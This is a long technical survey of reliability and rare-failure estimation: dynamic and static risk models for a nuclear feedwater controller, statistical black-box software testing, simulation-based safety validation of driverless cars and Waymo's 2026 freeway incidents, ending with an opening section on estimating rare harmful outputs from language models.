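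A digital controller is awkward to draw as a tree, even without software mistakes, because what it does next may depend on its memory, on messages between its computers and on the state of the plant. Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues (2008) wrote that there was no consensus on how to quantify the reliability of digital systems, and the NRC funded work on traditional and dynamic methods in parallel. *Modeling a Digital Feedwater Control System Using Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2009) modeled the same kind of controller as the dynamic benchmark.

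### The benchmark controller

*Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Aldemir, Stovsky and colleagues, 2007) defined the benchmark, modelling it on the feedwater controller of an operating reactor. *A Benchmark Implementation of Two Dynamic Methodologies* (Aldemir, Guarro and colleagues, 2009) then analysed it with two methods. The controller's task is similar to the one in the tank problem, which Tunc Aldemir had introduced two decades earlier. The controller must keep the water in a steam generator within 2 inches of a set level, and it has failed if the water rises more than 30 inches above that level or falls more than 24 inches below it.

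A main computer reads the sensors and calculates how far to open the valves and how fast to run the feedwater pump. A backup computer stands ready to take over. Separate small controllers pass the commands on to the pump, the main valve and a bypass valve, and a spare can take over for the main valve. The parts can fail in several ways:

- **Computers.** A computer may lose one or both of its sensors of a given type, or crash. It may also send wrong values without noticing. If both computers are down, the small controllers freeze the pump and valves at their last valid settings.
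- **Small controllers.** Their output may go to the maximum, to the minimum, to zero or to an arbitrary value.
- **Pump and valves.** They may stick where they are.

The frozen settings are hard to represent in a fault tree, because their effect depends on what the plant was doing before the failure. Aldemir and colleagues therefore analysed a day on which the reactor's power rises from 70% to 78% over 8 hours, stays there for 8 hours and returns to 70% over the last 8. If the main valve sticks while power is rising, the feedwater can't keep up with the steam and the water level falls too low, whereas a valve that sticks while power is falling makes the level rise too high. The effect also depends on the starting conditions. In one simulation that began with 1% too much feedwater, a valve that stuck while power was rising led to a high level instead.

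### Working backwards and working forwards

The dynamic flowgraph method works backwards from the failure. The analyst divides each variable into a few states and links the variables with decision tables. The water level, for instance, has five states. According to one row of its table, if the feedwater flow is below 15% of its maximum, the steam flow is between 15% and 70%, and the level is normal, the level will be one state lower at the next time step. The program starts from "level too low" and looks up every combination of conditions that could have produced it, then every combination that could have produced those, until it has covered the chosen number of time steps.

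The results are called prime implicants, which are minimal cut sets for variables with more than two states, with times attached. The method found 1,197 of them for a low level and 138 for a high one. Many overlap. For example, the two most likely ones for a low level both describe a stuck main valve and differ only in which backup part still works. Adding their probabilities would count the stuck valve twice, so the program first converts the list into combinations that cannot occur together.

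This search is complete for the model, which is an advantage over simulating from chosen starting points, but it cannot find a type of component failure that the analyst left out. It also takes a lot of computation. The model had about 40 variables with an average of four states each. Aldemir and colleagues put the number of possible system states at about 2.6 million, which is 40⁴. But 40 variables with four states each have 4⁴⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. They let the search run for up to 72 hours, enough to cover two time steps of 8 hours each.

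Parhizkar notes that analysts have also applied the flowgraph method to rocket control systems and chemical batch processes, and that a 2011 NASA guide recommends it for interactions between software and the system it controls.

The second method, Aldemir's cell-to-cell mapping, works forwards and calculates the probability of moving between ranges of water level and states of the components. The components had 92,160 possible combinations of states, which the team cut to 3,000 by merging those with similar effects on the water level. When a failed device sent arbitrary values, the program picked them at random. The team repeated the calculation 30 times with different random values, and the total probabilities hardly changed.

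### How well the two methods agreed

Separate teams built the two models. The table compares their results with a simple hand calculation that multiplies the main valve's published failure rate, 4.2 in 100,000 per hour, by the hours in which a stuck valve would do harm.

| Method | Level too low, while power rises | Level too high |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic flowgraph | 0.0419% | 0.0668% |
| Cell-to-cell | 0.0415% | 0.0740% |
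| By hand, stuck main valve only | 0.034% (8 hours) | 0.067% (16 hours) |

The flowgraph team first estimated the probability of a high level at only 0.0334%, because they had analyzed just the 8 hours of falling power. A valve that sticks during the steady period before that also causes a high level once the power drops. They extended their analysis to 16 hours to match the other team's.

The methods agree closely, as Aldemir and colleagues concluded, but largely because both multiplied the same valve failure rate by the same number of hours. Adding the two power supplies, for the computers and for the small controllers, brings the hand calculation for a low level to 0.041%. So the comparison is a weak test of how well either method handles the digital parts.

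The gap for a high level is more informative. Aldemir and colleagues noticed that the two methods ranked different causes second, and attributed this to the cell-to-cell model merging states, so that several small causes appear as one larger one, "computer freeze". But in the flowgraph results, the causes other than the stuck valve add up to far too little to fill the gap. The computers' power supply is a better explanation. It fails 4.8 times in a million hours, which gives a probability of 0.0077% over 16 hours, exactly the figure listed for computer freeze. Losing this supply freezes the valve in place in the cell-to-cell model, which leads to a high level when reactor power falls, but it closes the valve in the flowgraph model, which leads to a low level. As with the tank, the disagreement comes from how the two teams described the equipment.

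In the cell-to-cell results, wrong values from the computers caused only 0.7% of the low-level failures over the day. That share comes from experiments at the University of Virginia, where researchers flipped bits in the memory and registers of the real controller's computers to imitate brief hardware faults. Of 2,400 experiments, 155 were invalid and 752 had no effect. The system handled the fault in all but one of the remaining 1,493. The experiments left out common-cause failures. They also did not cover mistakes in the program or its specification, so the benchmark gives a failure probability for a controller with perfect software.

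### What the authors concluded about practical use

Aldemir and colleagues recommended dynamic methods for particular systems within a plant and static PRA for the rest. They saw the two dynamic methods as complementary, with the flowgraph method finding combinations of failures and the cell-to-cell method following their timing in more detail. The flowgraph method had commercial software in a test version, while the cell-to-cell method had only research prototypes.

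They also showed how to insert the results into an existing plant model. In one example, the turbine shuts down, the usual backup supply of feedwater fails, and the plant needs its main feedwater system again. Failures of the digital controller then lead to a core melt about once in 5 million years, compared with once in 800,000 years for the system's other failures. These numbers are only a demonstration, because they came from the day of changing power at 70% to 78%, and a plant runs in a different mode just after its turbine shuts down.

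Critics of dynamic methods had asked for a "smoking gun", a case where such a method found an important accident that a static PRA had missed. Aldemir and colleagues did not claim to have one. They had found sequences missing from the conventional models, but without a way to quantify software errors, they could not show that any of these sequences mattered. For the same reason, they considered it premature to say whether digital upgrades make a plant safer or more dangerous.

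### Testing the program as a black box

An analyst can also ignore how the program works and test it. The tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile, runs the program on each one and counts the failures. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 - p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

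(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05 ≈ -3

For small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so p ≈ 3/n. The same formula with n = 300 gives the limit of one core melt per 100 reactor-years that applied in 1978.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 years |
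| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

The bit-flipping experiments show how this arithmetic can end up in a risk model. In 30 of them, the fault crashed the main computer, and the backup took over every time. With one of the formulas they used, Aldemir and colleagues estimated the chance of a failed takeover at 3/30, or 10%, and converted this into a failure rate. If they had run 300 such experiments with no failed takeovers, the rate would have been ten times lower for the same computer.

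The rule depends on several conditions that are easy to violate:

- **The profile has to be right.** Suppose a program always fails during start-up, which accounts for 1 demand in 200, and the testers never simulate a start-up. They can run 3,000 clean trials and report a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 when the true figure is at least 5 in 1,000.
- **The trials have to include the program's history.** In 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Its clock had drifted by a third of a second over 100 hours of continuous operation. Tests that restart the computer each time would not reveal such a fault.
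- **Someone has to recognise a failure.** If the check on the output misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.
- **The program has to stay the same.** A programmer who fixes a fault has produced a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again. Leaving the fault in and continuing to count gives a limit of about 4.7/n after one failure.

### A test campaign for a reactor in Idaho

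In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) used this method to test the digital control system of an experimental loop in the Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. They wanted a probability of failure on demand that a PRA could use.

They took the profile from a PRA, which already lists the situations in which a safety system may have to act and how likely each one is. A plant simulator then turned each situation into the signals that the control system would receive. Tests drawn this way include each situation in proportion to its probability, so the share of tests that fail directly estimates the failure probability. However, the tests will omit any situation missing from the PRA, and errors in the simulator will make the signals unrealistic.

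For many nuclear systems, it is feasible to run enough tests. Running 10,000 tests without a failure would put the program's failure probability below 3 in 10,000, which is low enough to be useful when the pumps and valves it controls fail about once in 1,000 demands.

### The limits set out in 1993

Aircraft have a much stricter target, commonly less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for an airliner's flight-critical systems. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can show by testing that software meets this target. By the 3/n rule, the testing would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

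Butler and Finelli also considered a way around the problem: having separate teams write different versions of a program and the computers vote on the output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and are independent, both fail together in only 1 hour out of 10 billion. But independence is an assumption, and checking it to that precision would take as long as testing a single program that reliable. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programmers wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

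Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), which also considered other kinds of evidence. They pointed out that a clean record alone is weak evidence about the future. If a Bayesian assessor starts out treating every value of p as equally likely, then after n clean trials the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about 50%. An assessor who is confident of a billion hours without failure after a few thousand hours of tests must have been almost that confident before the tests.

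Neither paper shows that software this reliable cannot exist. Airliners have since flown a very large number of hours, but regulators approved the aircraft before that record existed.

### Combining tests with other evidence

A Bayesian assessor accepts this arithmetic but also considers other evidence about the program. A small program that experts have inspected, or whose main properties someone has proved mathematically, may contain no dangerous fault. Its failure probability would then be exactly zero, however long it runs. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo developed this idea in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013).

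Suppose the assessor gives a probability θ that the program is free of faults before testing, and knows nothing about p if it isn't. The program then passes n tests. The chance that it fails at least once in the next m demands is

(1 - θ) × (1 - p)ⁿ × [1 - (1 - p)ᵐ] / [θ + (1 - θ) × (1 - p)ⁿ]

To be cautious, the assessor can use the value of p that makes this chance largest. A very large p would have shown up in the tests, and a very small one will rarely cause trouble later, so the worst case is in between.

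| Prior confidence that the program has no faults | Chance of failure over as many demands as the tests | Over ten times as many | Over any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | At most 17% | At most 40% | At most 50% |
| 90% | At most 2.6% | At most 7.3% | At most 10% |
| 99% | At most 0.25% | At most 0.72% | At most 1% |

If the assessor is 90% sure before testing that the program is perfect, the chance of failure over a period as long as the tests falls from about 50% to at most 2.6%. This requires no assumption about how often a faulty program would fail. Over a very long period, though, the tests stop helping, and the upper limit on the chance of failure is the assessor's initial doubt, here 10%. To claim a 1 in a million chance of any failure over the life of a fleet, the assessor would have to be 99.9999% sure beforehand that the program is perfect.

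Numbers like that are hard to justify. If a team's last 100 programs were all free of faults, the 3/n rule supports only 97% confidence in the next one, and only if it resembles the others. A proof can do better, but it shows only that the program meets its specification, which may be wrong. The reply therefore works best for targets such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, which plant protection systems often need. It does little to weaken the 1993 conclusion about one in a billion.

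### Controllers that learn from data

Some researchers want to use neural networks for plant control. The 3/n rule applies to a trained network as to any other program, because the rule requires no knowledge of what is inside. But an inspector cannot compare a network with a specification line by line, as with ordinary code. This weakens the case for a high prior probability that the network is free of faults, so more of the evidence has to come from tests.

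Retraining makes earlier tests less useful. If an operator retrains a controller every month and runs 3,000 clean tests each time, it will have 360,000 after ten years, but only 3,000 on the version in use. To count the others, the operator would have to argue that the versions fail on the same inputs, but retraining is meant to change how the network behaves.

A plant can depend less on the network by keeping a separate protection system. In the feedwater benchmark, a controller that lets the water fall too low causes an initiating event, and another system then has to shut down the reactor. If the controller causes one such event every ten years and the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands, the reactor fails to shut down when it should about once in a million years. The plant can check the controller's rate against operating records within a few decades. The calculation holds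 only if whatever causes the network to fail, such as a faulty level sensor, does not also cause the protection system to fail.

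## Driverless cars tested as black boxes in simulation

Driverless cars use neural networks to interpret their surroundings and, in some designs, to decide how to drive. As with neural networks for plant control, most of the evidence about their safety must come from tests. Testing on real roads takes a long time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the arithmetic behind the 3/n rule to calculate in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more people per mile than American drivers do. Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, where they can make dangerous traffic more common without putting anyone at risk.

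### The simulated world and the car inside it

The simulator creates a road, weather and other vehicles, and turns them into the camera images and distance readings that the car's sensors would produce. The driving software receives these signals and sends back commands for steering and braking. The simulator moves the car, the other vehicles react, and the cycle repeats many times a second until the run ends. The analyst needs only the outcome of the run, and so can test the software as a black box.

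O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, define the quantity to estimate as

p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ)

- X is everything random in a run, such as the weather and the positions, speeds and habits of the other drivers.
- P₀ is the distribution of X in ordinary traffic. It plays the same role as the operational profile of a program.
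- f(X) measures safety. It is usually the shortest time to collision during the run, meaning the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept moving as they were.
- γ is the threshold below which a run counts as dangerous.

O'Kelly and colleagues estimate the probability of a crash instead of trying to prove the software correct, because no car can avoid every crash that other drivers cause. Correct driving is also hard to define. A car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck breaks a rule but may save lives.

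Some methods from nuclear engineering need more information than the outcome of a simulation. Parhizkar cites a 2018 study that applied cell-to-cell mapping, Aldemir's method for the tank, to the control systems of autonomous vehicles. But a network that processes camera images has far too many possible inputs to divide into cells.

### Importance sampling

Crude Monte Carlo draws traffic situations from P₀ and counts the crashes. Importance sampling draws them from another distribution, q, in which crashes are more common, and corrects for the difference. Let I(x) be 1 if situation x ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. Then

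p = Σ I(x) P₀(x) = Σ I(x) × [P₀(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

The last expression is the average of I(x) × P₀(x)/q(x) over situations drawn from q. The analyst can therefore run n simulations from q and calculate

p ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = P₀(x)/q(x)

The ratio w is called the weight. If q makes a situation 10,000 times as common as it is in real traffic, a crash in that situation counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every situation that could end in a crash.

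Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000 but happens in 10% of runs sampled from q, with nearly equal weights. Then 1,000 runs produce about 100 events, and the relative error is √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or about 9.5%. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 11 million runs for the same precision.

The ideal q would generate only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. But building this distribution requires knowing p, so analysts have to approximate it.

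A poor approximation can be worse than none. Suppose half of the probability in the example comes from cars that cut in (5 in a million) and half from trucks stopped in the lane. The analyst chooses a q in which cut-in crashes happen in 10% of runs and stopped-truck crashes in only 1 run in a million. A cut-in crash then has a weight of 0.00005, and a stopped-truck crash has a weight of 5. With 1,000 runs, there is a 99.9% chance that no stopped-truck crash appears, and the analyst reports about 5 in a million, half the true value, with an apparent error of 9.5%. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, a single stopped-truck crash raises the estimate to 5 in 1,000, which is 500 times too high. The estimate is still correct on average. Guided simulation has a similar weakness when its plan leaves out a type of accident.

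Weights also spread out when q changes the probabilities of many random choices at once, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its choices. If q makes each of 100 choices 10% more or less likely, the weights can range from 0.00007 to nearly 38,000.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones, and nobody has to design q. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described it in 1951 for particles passing through a barrier. For a car, the intermediate events can be shorter and shorter times to collision, L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = γ. A run that gets below one level has also been below all the earlier ones, so

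P(f ≤ γ) = P(f ≤ L₁) × P(f ≤ L₂ | f ≤ L₁) × … × P(f ≤ L_K | f ≤ L_{K-1})

An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can be split into five steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each, since 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. With 1,000 runs per step, the procedure is as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 situations from P₀ and keep the 100 with the shortest times to collision. The longest time among these 100 is L₁.
2. Copy the 100 situations until there are 1,000 again, and change each copy slightly, for instance by moving a car a few metres. Undo any change that brings the time to collision back above L₁. Accept or reject the others at random, according to how likely they are in ordinary traffic.
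3. Keep the 100 most dangerous of the new situations, which sets L₂, and repeat until the level reaches γ.
4. Multiply the five fractions.

Each step has a relative error of 9.5%. If the steps are independent, the total error is √5 times as large, or 21%. Reducing it to 9.5% takes 5,000 runs per step, or 25,000 in all. That is 25 times as many as in the importance sampling example, but about 1/440 as many as crude Monte Carlo needs. The advantage over crude Monte Carlo grows as the event gets rarer. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, nine steps take about 81,000 runs in total, while crude Monte Carlo takes 110 billion.

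In practice the copies resemble one another, which makes the error larger. The early steps can also discard a whole type of crash if the situations that lead to it look safe at first. Structural engineers use a closely related method, subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001 to estimate how likely buildings are to fail in earthquakes.

### A stretch of Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues tested two learned driving systems, one of which used camera images, on a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic at the same place controlled the five other cars, and 404 of the networks' parameters varied from run to run, so some simulated drivers were more aggressive than others.

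The team found q by the cross-entropy method. They simulated a batch of runs, selected the most dangerous 1%, shifted the distribution toward them and repeated the process. Under the resulting q, other cars boxed in the test car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The table shows estimates for the system without a camera, in dangerous runs per million, with their standard errors.

| Threshold for time to collision | Crude, 1.3 million runs | Crude, 100,000 runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
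|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Importance sampling helped with the rarest events and made no difference at 0.20. But the comparison leaves out the 100 batches of 5,000 runs that the team used to find q. Crude Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a smaller error than importance sampling in every row. Importance sampling did better on the camera-based system, because the search took only 20,000 runs and the error for the rarest event fell by more than half.

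At the 0.19 threshold, the importance sampling estimate was about 2.5 standard errors below the most precise crude estimate. For the camera-based system, all four importance sampling estimates were lower than the crude ones. Poor coverage would produce this pattern, but chance could too, because the four thresholds share the same runs.

### A commercial driver-assistance system

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested Comma AI's OpenPilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes on highways under a driver's supervision. They simulated a 1 km stretch of highway with five other cars and varied the weather. Each run lasted at most 10 seconds and counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, whether or not the cars touched.

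About 1 run in 10,000 failed. Each run covers 200 m at 20 metres a second, so this is one failure in 2,000 km. Multilevel splitting was less efficient than crude Monte Carlo for events more common than 1 in 1,000, but it cut the variance by up to a factor of ten for rarer ones. The team then trained a model on the failures and used it as q for importance sampling. This reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 100, including those spent on splitting. The reference value came from 160,000 crude runs, which would have contained only about 16 failures, so it has an error of about 25%.

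OpenPilot had already driven more than 10 million miles. At the estimated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles, it would have failed more than 8,000 times, yet few incidents had become public. The estimate could still be right, because human drivers were supervising and many of the failures would have been near misses. Most of the cars also had radar, which the simulator could not represent. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing versions of the software than for predicting crashes.

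The developers learned more from the failures, which fell into four groups by weather (glaring sun or heavy rain) and by how fast the cars were approaching each other. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software did not allow enough for this uncertainty and accelerated into that car. Testing the two parts separately could have missed the problem.

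### Traffic that turns hostile at chosen moments

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, found a way to keep the weights under control over many time steps. All the simulated drivers behave normally most of the time. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one selected vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The weight of a run is

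w = Π P₀(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k)

Here s_k is the traffic situation at step k and u_k is what the other drivers do. The ratio is 1 at every step where the drivers follow their normal distribution, so only the few critical steps affect the weight.

The network is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for choices that make the estimate more precise. In a simpler test, where the aim was to cause crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning failed because crashes are so rare. Feng and colleagues solved this by training only on critical moments, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in that test.

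On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million runs of 400 m in normal traffic and 3.2 times per 1,000 runs in the hostile traffic. The new method needed 91,000 runs for an error margin of 30% at 90% confidence, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million that crude Monte Carlo would have needed. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in the hostile traffic, but the unequal weights cancelled about nine-tenths of the possible reduction in runs.

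The team then tested a real car, driven by the open-source software Autoware, among virtual traffic on two test tracks in Michigan. They reached the same error margin after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, instead of the estimated 25 million and 21 million otherwise needed. Because the traffic was virtual, the tests covered real steering and braking but not the car's ability to see real traffic. The error margin is calculated only from the tests that were run, so it would not reveal a type of crash that none of them produced.

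### Finding failures and estimating their probability

Many tools for testing cars search for failures without estimating how likely they are. Norden and colleagues point out that these searches often return exotic situations that give engineers little idea of what to fix first. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure instead. It uses reinforcement learning to find disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise, that lead to a crash and have the highest sum of log probabilities. Mark Koren and colleagues applied it to autonomous vehicles in 2018.

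The most likely failure may be a small part of the risk. Suppose one sequence of disturbances that causes a crash has a probability of 1 in a million, and 500 others each have a probability of 1 in 10 million. The total probability of a crash is 51 in a million, and the most likely sequence, which is the one stress testing finds, accounts for 2% of that. An engineer can fix that fault without knowing the total, but someone deciding whether to allow the car on public roads needs the total as well.

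*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Michigan group, uses both approaches. It combines a Driver Licensing Test with a Driving Intelligence Test and applies them in simulation and on a test track. The second test revealed three safety-critical cases that the team shows on video.

Studies from 2026 also use these tools to make cars safer. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses "risk fields", which describe how dangerous a vehicle's surroundings are, to guide a system that learns to drive. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) cites a 2026 follow-up by Feng and colleagues on using dense learning to overcome stagnating safety performance. A car trained and tested in the same simulator can learn to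 handle the simulator's traffic without getting better on the road. A developer would need a separate simulator or road data to detect this.

### The gap between simulation and road

An error in P₀ carries over into the estimate, as an error in a program's operational profile does. If real drivers turn out to cut in twice as often as simulated ones, importance sampling can correct the estimate just by reweighting the old runs. This doesn't work for situations the simulator cannot produce, because there are no runs to reweight.

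Traffic recordings are less informative about the rare behaviour that crashes depend on than about common behaviour. The public recordings from Interstate 80 cover only 45 minutes. The Michigan researchers have more data from permanent sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, described in CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023). O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of human drivers also don't show how people behave around a driverless car.

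Adapting the software to run in a simulator can also change how it behaves. OpenPilot's modules normally exchange messages without waiting for one another. Norden and colleagues made them run in a fixed order to make each test exactly repeatable. This order also hides any fault that depends on two messages arriving in an unusual order. Searching for failures is less sensitive to all these errors than estimating probabilities is, because an engineer can check on a test track whether a simulated failure is real.

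### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By its own analysis, its cars were in 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82%, or about 180 crashes instead of 1,020. The reduction was 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers.

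The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference in crashes serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the institute's results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

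| Vehicle and setting | What counts | Events per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPilot, simulated highway | Time to collision below 0.1 seconds | 800 |
| Feng and colleagues' model car, simulated two-lane highway | Any crash | 0.6 |
| Waymo, real streets | Crash with an injury | 0.67 |
| Human drivers, same areas | Crash with an injury | 3.77 |

The values in the second and third rows are close only by coincidence, because they describe different cars, roads and kinds of crash. A proper check would compare simulated and observed rates for the same software on the same streets. Waymo's record is long enough for such a check on injury crashes, but not on deaths. Its mileage is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back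 of a Waymo and another car then hit the rider.

Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026) that Waymo's software keeps changing, so its safety record may not reflect the current version. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that overall safety figures can understate the importance of unusual situations. Waymo's figures for human drivers also exclude freeways, where Waymo's next problem arose.

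### Closed freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025) reports that the company had tested freeway driving in simulation and on closed courses, with thousands of synthetic scenarios, and had staged rare events such as cars flipping over. Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director at Waymo, said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

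In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. The company paused freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

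On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in every market.

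Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries in the construction closure, so crash statistics do not capture the problem. The lack of a collision is only weak evidence of safety, because even three independent entries would rule out only a collision chance above 63% per entry. The entries probably weren't independent, since the cars belonged to one fleet and met the same closure, which makes this look like a common-cause failure.

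Waymo said in May that its cars safely passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (quoted in SFist, *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral*, 2026). At that rate, a dozen wrong entries in two months would be a failure rate of about 1 in 50,000. But most of those passes were probably through work zones on city streets. Workers on a closed freeway face the failure rate for that setting, which could be far higher.

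### Whether simulation could have foreseen the closures

The three published test environments could not have predicted these incidents. Feng and colleagues varied the moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and list temporary changes to the road among the things a complete test would add. O'Kelly's and Norden's teams measured time to collision. By that measure, driving into an empty closed lane is safe, and so is passing a police car with plenty of room.

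A simulator that included closures and counted any entry into a closed lane as a failure might well have revealed the problem, even without data on how often closures occur. Kreitmann's remark shows that Waymo knew before the service opened that freeway construction could be different, so this type of event was foreseeable. Estimating the probability of such a failure would have been harder, because the analyst would also need to know how often crews use each arrangement of cones, signs and trucks. Waymo's cars could collect this data, since they pass thousands of work zones a day.

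It is unclear whether Waymo simulated closures like the one near Burlingame. The failure may have occurred because its simulations lacked such closures or made them too unlike real ones. The November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for the same problem, so any tests of those corrections were not enough. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road and still not understand the context. If that is the cause, simulating more copies of the same few closures would not help much.

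A simulation of the car alone also leaves out the people who supervise and maintain it. In the May incident that became public, a passenger's video showed that a remote operator had taken over before the car sped through the construction zone, SFist reports. *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) uses fault trees and diagrams similar to event trees to study how remote operators and maintenance crews can prevent accidents or fail to. It identifies hazards but doesn't estimate their probabilities.

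California will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. If the state wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 10,000 closures, it would need about 30,000 trials with no entries, by the 3/n rule. A simulator could run them quickly, but they would count as 30,000 trials only if the simulated closures varied as much as real ones do.

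## Rare harmful outputs of language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but the output is usually partly random, so a model may refuse the same request thousands of times and then comply. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If one answer in a million were harmful, there would be more than 2,500 harmful answers a day, yet a test with 3,000 prompts would have a 99.7% chance of finding none.

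### Exact probabilities but no water level

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product over all its tokens:

P(y | x) = Π P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t-1})

Importance sampling is easier for language models than for driverless cars, where analysts had to estimate P₀ from recordings of traffic. If an analyst draws answers from another model, Q, in which failures are more common, the analyst can compute the weight P(y | x)/Q(y | x) exactly from the two models' token probabilities. An analyst can also stop a language model after any token, copy the unfinished answer and continue it in several ways, as a driver program does with a reactor code.

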